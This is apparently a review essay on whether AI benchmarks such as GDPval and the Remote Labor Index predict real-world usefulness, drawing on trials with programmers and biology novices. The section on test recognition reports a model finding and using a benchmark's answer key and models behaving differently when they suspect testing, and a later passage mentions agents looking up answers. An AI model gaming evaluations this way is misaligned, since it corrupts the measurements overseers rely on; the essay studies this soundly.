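Mazeika and colleagues compared the length of their projects with that of real freelance jobs. They looked up 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers and found that the average job took about as long as the average project in the index. Their evidence that the index has a similar mix of work to Upwork is weaker, because they classified the names of Upwork's categories, which gives a small category as much weight as a large one. They acknowledge that the actual jobs lean more toward software.

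A project counts as automated if graders judge that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent automated 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, but the testing conditions have since changed. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, where some had been limited to one hour, and a second AI system criticizes their work before they submit it. Some of the rise may come from these changes, although they probably also bring the test closer to how people use agents.

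Grading so far has been easy because most failures are obvious. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They checked every success, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. With a sample of 50, the rate of wrong failures could still be as high as about 6%.

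GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also differ on whether longer tasks are harder for AI. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with task length. The Center for AI Safety explains that models still can't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish some long ones, such as digital art, in minutes. Each pattern probably holds for its own mix of tasks, so a claim about how length affects difficulty would need to specify the kind of work.

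### Prompts drawn from logs

A log of what people ask a chatbot comes closest to the list of situations that Brunswik's critics said nobody had. A company with such a log can sample requests from it at random, so common and rare requests appear in roughly their true proportions.

Few public benchmarks work that way, because designers select the prompts in the log that are useful for testing. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined how much of real use remains after this selection. Two trained coders rated benchmarks on eight features of interaction, such as whether the score reflects how a model handles unclear requests or whether the model helps users check its answers. One of the benchmarks was WildBench, which its designers built from more than a million logged conversations.

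WildBench got no credit for measuring whether a model helps users check answers, adapts to a particular person or lets people steer how it works. It scores responses with an AI judge and a checklist for each task, so it measures how good an answer is, not how well the conversation went. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, got partial credit for four of the eight features. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, got partial credit for one. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that what a benchmark measures depends on how it is built, not on where its data comes from.

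The coders, who did not write the paper, agreed closely. But they rated what each benchmark scores, not how well its prompts match the log, so a benchmark with perfectly representative prompts could still get zeros in this audit.

Even unfiltered logs would underrepresent tasks that chatbots do badly, because people tend to stop asking for them. Someone who once got a useless spreadsheet may never request another, even if spreadsheets are a large part of their job. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval to cover areas where people were only beginning to use AI, which logs would mostly miss. Which tasks to sample depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether an update will annoy its current users should sample its logs, while an economist asking which jobs AI might change needs something more like GDPval.

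A developer can also use logs to test a new model before release. She takes a random sample of recorded conversations, removes the chatbot's last reply from each, and has the new model write its own. The share of replies in which the new model does something unwanted is a forecast of how often it will do so after release, and she can later check that forecast against actual use. This would be representative design followed by a test of veridicality. The forecast is best for a single reply, because everything the user wrote afterwards was a response to the old model. With an agent that uses websites and files, even a single step is hard to replay, since the sites and files may have changed. Outside researchers can rarely do this because they don't have the logs.

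A log also contains fewer independent situations than conversations, because one person may ask for the same kind of help every day and thousands may ask about the same news story. A developer who draws 10,000 conversations at random still gets an unbiased average, but her margin of error should reflect the number of users as well as conversations.

### How many situations a score rests on

One can calculate how precise the scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would be if their tasks were a random sample. The same calculation is possible for Agents' Last Exam, a newer benchmark of professional work with verifiable results. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the benchmark's 122 public tasks cover 55 sub-industries, and the top model is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

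| Benchmark | Top score | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 74% (February 2026) | 220 | up to 3.0 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% (July 2026) | 240 | 2.4 points |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 45.9% | 122 | 4.5 points |

These errors are large enough to affect rankings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart on the Remote Labor Index. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth with 42.6%, four tasks behind the leader.

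Extra grading helps only a little, just as extra judges don't make up for having few photographs. In GDPval's first evaluation, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model. If a model nearly always succeeds or fails at the same tasks, the standard error of a 74% score is close to three points, compared with about one point if all the comparisons are treated as independent.

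The tasks may not be fully independent either. GDPval's published set has five tasks per occupation, and a model that is good at one of them is probably good at the others. If results within an occupation correlated at .2, the 220 tasks would give about as much information as 122 independent ones. Patwardhan and colleagues also report results for each occupation, but with five tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 22 points. Those results can suggest where a model is weak but not much more.

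Nobody drew the tasks at random, though, so the standard errors leave out any bias in how professionals, freelancers and researchers chose them.

### What the model takes the test to be

Bronfenbrenner's concern with how the subject experiences the setting also applies to AI systems. A task copied exactly from someone's job can still differ from real use if the model responds to it as a test.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence that models do this. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of difficult web searches, the model noticed that a question looked like a benchmark question, worked out which benchmark it came from, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore partly reflected its skill at finding test answers. In one of Anthropic's evaluations of the later Opus 4.7, the model wrote in about 9% of transcripts that it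 might be in a test.

Models don't always say when they recognize a test. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of recognition far more often in a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, than in real conversations, and also found them in 16% of a test of destructive coding. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, so realistic content didn't prevent recognition. The comparison with real conversations has limits, because those conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, and chatbot conversations differ from coding problems in many ways besides not being tests.

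Recognizing a test also seems to affect a model's behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, experimentally changed how much a model reasoned about being tested and found that it behaved worse when it did less of this reasoning. Training meant to reduce the bad behavior also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

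How much test recognition matters depends on the claim. A model that succeeds at a task during a test can do that task, whether or not it recognized the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues think such claims about ability hold up, while claims about how often a model does something are weaker. Claims that a bad behavior stays below some limit, as in their invented example of deception, are the weakest. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index mostly measure what models can do, so recognition probably distorts their scores less than it distorts tests of honesty. It could still distort the scores if a model looked for the expected answer instead of doing the work.

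The way a test is set up can change a model's behavior even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much models flatter or agree with users, and found a 24-point gap on its scale between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Test designers who rewrite people's messages into neat questions could therefore change the result without meaning to.

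Drawing prompts from logs should make a test look more like real use, because the prompts come from real use. But if a replay leaves out the instructions, tools or earlier messages that the product would have supplied, the model may still be in a recognizably different situation. The surest check is to compare its behavior in the replay with its behavior in the product, using the same scoring rule for both.

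### What resemblance is good for

Lifelike tests have shown which skills the models lack. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons graders gave for rejecting early agents' work and found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had wanted 8 minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one picture to the next. A multiple-choice exam on video editing or architecture would not have revealed these problems. The errands test was also valuable because it revealed problems that conventional tests missed.

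The results are also hard to dismiss as artificial. Clients paid for most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and graders see a professional's version next to the AI's. People who have done this kind of work can compare the two and judge for themselves, which they can't do with a score on abstract puzzles. This is close to face validity, and it gives professionals a reason to take part and point out unrealistic tasks.

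Grading these tests takes many hours of human work. A GDPval comparison takes a professional over an hour on average, so a full evaluation with nine comparisons per task could take about 2,000 hours per model, or less if graders rank several models' work at once. In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index*, grading all 240 projects three times takes about 140 hours, at 11.4 minutes per grading. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as the AI's mistakes become harder to spot, and they list its expense as a reason they can't test new agents often.

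The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge as a cheaper alternative to human graders. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the graders' 3.3%, then used it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated how good the new ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. GDPval's automated grader did better, agreeing with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves, but Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider it a full substitute.

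Privacy limits what test designers can include. Mazeika and colleagues blurred clients' faces, replaced company names, and left out most legal work. The data most typical of a workplace, such as customer records and internal messages, are also those that companies are least able to share. Brand and Burnham add that removing private information may make what remains simpler.

Realistic tasks can also go out of date. About 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

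The most persistent bias in these tests is toward self-contained tasks. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a model gets one request, works alone and hands in one result. Many jobs consist largely of the work around such requests, like finding out what a client wants, noticing that the request is a mistake, or revising a draft after a meeting. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but say that, for this reason, even top scores wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job. They think people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

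People use AI models through products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues describe two hypothetical medical products built on the same model, one of which has to ask about a patient's history and allergies before it answers. The products would behave differently, but no test of the model alone could reveal the difference. In an experiment with 180 conversations, the researchers gave three models the same instruction to help users check the models' answers. One model followed it almost perfectly, while another didn't change at all, so designers can't assume that a product feature will work equally well with every model.

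Two lifelike tests can also rank the same models differently. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points behind its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. A deficit of that size normally means winning about 44% of comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra was about 90 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 63%. Both tests resemble office work, and both results could be right. A company choosing between the two models would have to decide which test is more like its own work, or try both models and measure the results.

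## Whether AI scores predict deployment outcomes (2025 to 2026)

A benchmark is veridical, in the neuropsychologists' sense, if models' scores on it predict how much each model helps its users. To show this, researchers need scores for several models and a record of what happened when people used each one. Most trials so far have covered a single generation of models, so they can show that people got less from a model than its scores suggested, but not whether a higher-scoring model would have helped them more.

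### Experienced programmers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

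In the trial, jobs took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The programmers were wrong only about the effect of AI, since their estimates of how long each job would take correlated at about .6 with the actual times.

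Becker and colleagues looked for explanations in screen recordings and interviews. The programmers already knew their code very well, the projects were very large, and the AI tools missed unwritten conventions. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

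The trial compared working with AI to working without it, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two versions of one model. It shows a gap between expectations and results in one setting, but it can't show whether benchmark scores would have predicted which of two models helped more.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial (METR, 2026).

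| Programmers | Effect of AI on time | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI probably saves programmers more time now, but it considers the new figures unreliable, so they are weak evidence that AI became more useful as its scores rose. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because some people worked on something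 else while an AI agent was running.

Even with perfect data, the two trials would give only two points, too few to test whether scores predict savings. The tools around the models also improved between the trials, and programmers had more practice with them, so the models' higher scores would be only one possible reason for a saving.

Studies of programmers in their ordinary jobs look more favorable to AI. Becker and colleagues cite several that found output increases of 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. But AI can raise all three without making anyone more productive, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. None of these measures shows whether programmers released more software or anyone used it.

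### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified checks a model's bug fix by running automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also has to accept the fix. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five models. Nearly all the fixes had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

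The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68% of them. To account for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even then, acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than the test scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half the fixes that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. This may help explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial, when the leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own.

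A buyer could correct for the gap between test scores and acceptance rates if it were the same for every model, but there are signs that it isn't. Maintainers faulted GPT-5's code quality much more often than that of Anthropic's models. Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

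The study is therefore strong evidence of a gap between test scores and acceptance rates, but weak evidence about whether the scores predict those rates. With only five models, the correlation between them would have to exceed .88 to be statistically significant. METR doesn't claim that the benchmark is useless for comparing models. It notes that the models had one attempt at each fix, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after a maintainer's comments.

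### Beginners in a laboratory

The trial of medical chatbots by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among the general public, who named relevant conditions far less often when using the models than the models did alone. Scores also did little to predict results across tasks, but three models were too few to test whether the one with the best exam scores was the most helpful.

Leading AI models outperform experts on biology benchmarks, and governments and AI companies worry that such models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run in the summer of 2025, of how much models help beginners. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing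 a virus. Half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the researchers chose partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. The other half could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

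The people with AI did somewhat better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

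Benchmark questions come from experts who know the right terms, but the models frequently gave the beginners incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and the beginners often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more didn't do better in the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes for this comparison.

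The trial shows that high scores went with at most a modest benefit for one group of beginners. Nobody can link the results to any one model's score, because participants could switch between models. The models also changed during the trial, as participants got GPT-5 on the 28th of the 39 working days and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th.

### The same model on a website

Evaluators usually test a model through its API, a connection that lets a program send it questions directly. Most people use a chat website instead, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website, repeating each question five times.

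Models scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API than on the websites, and their answers were slightly more consistent. The gap varied widely between models and benchmarks. On a test of whether models flatter people who ask about moral disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse on the website. Adding what the researchers knew of the websites' hidden instructions to the API questions barely reduced the gap in accuracy.

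Wang and colleagues also checked whether the API scores put the seven systems in the same order as the website scores. The rank correlation averaged .52 over the nine benchmarks, but it varied with how much the systems differed.

| Benchmark | Range of scores across systems | Rank correlation between API and website |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | about 92% to 96% | .11 |
| AA-Omniscience, a test of reliable knowledge in many fields | about 12% to 63% | .96 |

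Systems with similar scores could rank differently through the API than on the website. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

Wang and colleagues are among the few AI researchers who cite Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe and define ecological validity as prediction of real-world behavior. Their study tests whether one test score predicts another, not whether scores predict what people achieved with the answers. They couldn't confirm that the website and the API were running exactly the same version of a model. But they turned off memory and, where possible, web search, so the website and API were probably more alike in the study than in ordinary use.

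### Higher scores with the same people

Testing whether higher scores bring better results requires changing the model while the people and their work stay the same. The US government accidentally created these conditions in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and three days later an export control directive cut off access for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% and Fable 5 had scored 80.0%.

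Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 Fable 5 users through the suspension and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days. To control for anything that affected everyone on a given day, Hua compared changes in this rate with changes among 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a margin from −1.4 to 4.3.

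Hua also examined upgrades from one Claude model to the next. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. In the week after switching, the same programmers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), based on five upgrades and 1,208 programmers. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than people who didn't switch (−4.9% to 10.2%).

This comes closest to testing whether scores predict outcomes, because both could change while the people stayed the same. The change in merge rate didn't differ detectably between upgrades, so larger gains in score didn't visibly go with larger gains in merge rate.

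The main problem is the outcome measure, the share of pull requests that were merged. Programmers who switched were already getting 94.5% of theirs merged, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 5.5 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied.

Hua recognized this and checked measures with more room to improve, including the share merged within an hour, which started at about 75%, and the number merged per week. Neither changed significantly, but the margin of error on the weekly count is wide enough to hide a useful gain. Hua cites a study by Ali Merali in which each year of model progress cut the time people took on assigned office tasks by about 8%. The Claude upgrades came two or three months apart, so a similar trend would produce a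 gain of only 1% or 2% per upgrade. Hua's data can't distinguish a gain that small from zero, so both studies may be right.

Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI jobs that the older model could already do. Their pull requests showed no sign of becoming more ambitious after an upgrade, which lends this some support. If Hua is right, the benchmark may have correctly measured an ability to solve hard problems, but few people were giving the models such problems. Another possibility is that better models helped in ways that wouldn't show up in merges, such as leaving fewer mistakes to fix later.

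### What ten models can show

No published study seems to have correlated benchmark scores with deployment outcomes across many models. The nearest ones compare benchmarks with each other or with people's opinions of the answers. *TRUEBench* (2025) tested 31 models on instructions typical of office work and found that two existing benchmarks explained 83% and 73% of the variance in the models' scores on its tasks, but those scores are also test results, not deployment outcomes. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their standing on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by people's preferences. Models that did better on the puzzles didn't always rank higher.

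*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to use benchmark scores to predict people's judgments of conversations. It covered many benchmarks but only four models, all from the Llama 2 family, so some combination of scores would almost certainly have fit the judgments.

Merali's study comes closest to a positive result, because it measured how fast people worked with models of different strength. But the researcher assigned the tasks, and the study's "year of progress" is based on dates rather than AI scores.

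Suppose someone did collect scores and outcomes for ten models and found a correlation of .6. To find the margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation to Fisher's z:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.6 / 0.4) = 0.693

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For ten models it is 1/√7, or 0.378, so the 95% interval for z is 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or −0.048 to 1.434. This converts to correlations from −.05 to .89, so the benchmark could predict usefulness very well or not at all.

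| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of .6 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −.60 to .97 |
| 10 | −.05 to .89 |
| 30 | .31 to .79 |
| 100 | .46 to .71 |

The true intervals are wider, because models from the same company aren't independent cases.

### Why the evidence is scarce

Adding older models to reach a sample of 30 makes a correlation between scores and usefulness hard to interpret. Newer models score higher on nearly everything, and over the same years people became better at using AI and companies built better products around it. Anything that increased over time, even a model's release date, would therefore correlate with usefulness. Comparing models released within a few months of each other avoids this problem, but it leaves few models, and the differences between them are small.

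Models that score high on one benchmark also tend to score high on most others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used five benchmark scores for each of 27 new models to predict the model's other scores, and half of the predictions were within 4.83 points. Earlier work that the paper cites found that a few underlying abilities account for much of the difference between models. If usefulness depends on the same general ability, almost any benchmark will help predict it. But the overlap between benchmarks makes it very hard to tell which one predicts usefulness best, and the one that looks best in a sample of ten models may do so by chance.

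Deployment outcomes depend on how people use a model as well as on its answers, which weakens the correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes. Suppose a benchmark correlates at .7 with the quality of a model's own answers, and that quality correlates at .6 with what users achieve. If the benchmark is related to users' results only through the quality of the answers, the two correlate at .7 × .6, or .42. A researcher would need about 42 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. The medical chatbot trial had about 325 people in each group, so a similar trial of 42 models would need more than 13,000 people.

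Models also go out of date before researchers can measure and report their effects. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026 and published in September, by which time Anthropic had replaced it several times. Results on slower outcomes, such as whether a company's software has fewer faults a year later, would arrive after several more generations of models.

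AI companies are in the best position to do this research, because they can randomly assign users to different models and compare the results. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that the websites they tested were doing something like this. Companies seldom publish the results, and they may record only whether users came back or liked an answer, not whether it helped.

### Whether outcomes should be the standard

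Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing and that evaluators should measure utility, which they define as how much using an AI system changes a person's ability to reach a goal. They collected 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. One is a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked good in its developer's tests, but it missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients.

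Their definition shows that "outcome" can mean different things. Evaluators can compare what someone does using AI with what the same person could do without it at that moment, or compare the person's unaided ability before and after months of use. A student may write better essays with a chatbot but become no better, or even worse, at writing alone. The programming trials measured only the immediate benefit.

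The 28 cases are good evidence that a strong score doesn't guarantee a useful system, but they can't show how often scores mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered them to document the problem. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score means little without reason to believe that it is a good estimate of performance on similar real tasks, and that such reasons are usually missing. This argument doesn't depend on counting failures, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the score, as Suchy and colleagues did for users of lifelike tests.

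There is a good case against making outcomes the standard for everything. They take a long time to measure, and a company deciding between two versions of a model in training needs an answer within days. They also depend on the setting. The 2025 slowdown applied to experts working on code they knew well, and an AI developer guided by that result might have neglected the beginners and small projects that AI could help more.

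Deployment outcomes are also noisy. With 731 public tasks, SWE-Bench Pro was precise enough to show that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6 to 15 points. Even with thousands of programmers, Hua couldn't establish whether one model got more work merged than the other. A developer who chose between similar models by merge rates would often be choosing at random. The benchmark's precision explains why developers rely on it, though it doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything relevant.

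Surveys are faster but not very reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects that these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

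In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators read the records of what an agent did during a test as well as its score. Such records show, for example, that some agents found the answers online and that others charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. On a simulated airline help desk, faulty and ambiguous tasks had made agents look much less reliable than they were. Reading logs can give reasons to expect that a score won't carry over to real use, but evaluators would still need outcomes from real use to measure how well it does.

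These views concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Benchmarks are a reasonable way to choose between versions of a model during development. Someone who tells a hospital or a government that a higher score means a more useful model is making a claim about outcomes and should have outcome evidence for it, though not necessarily from every model.

But evidence from older models is useful only if scores relate to outcomes in the same way for newer ones, and Hua's explanation gives a reason to doubt that they do. While models fail at many ordinary jobs, a better score may mean that people can hand over more of their work. Once models can do most of the jobs people give them, a higher score may change little until people hand over harder ones. If so, researchers would have to repeat their validation studies every few model generations, and could report only how well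 a benchmark had predicted usefulness for recent models.

Waiting for outcomes makes least sense for dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may already have happened. Validating a benchmark of virology knowledge against actual attacks would be unacceptable, so trials like the one with laboratory beginners measure what people can do with a model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The results of these trials also lag behind the models, and Hong and colleagues caution that theirs may not be a good estimate of the worst that newer models could enable.
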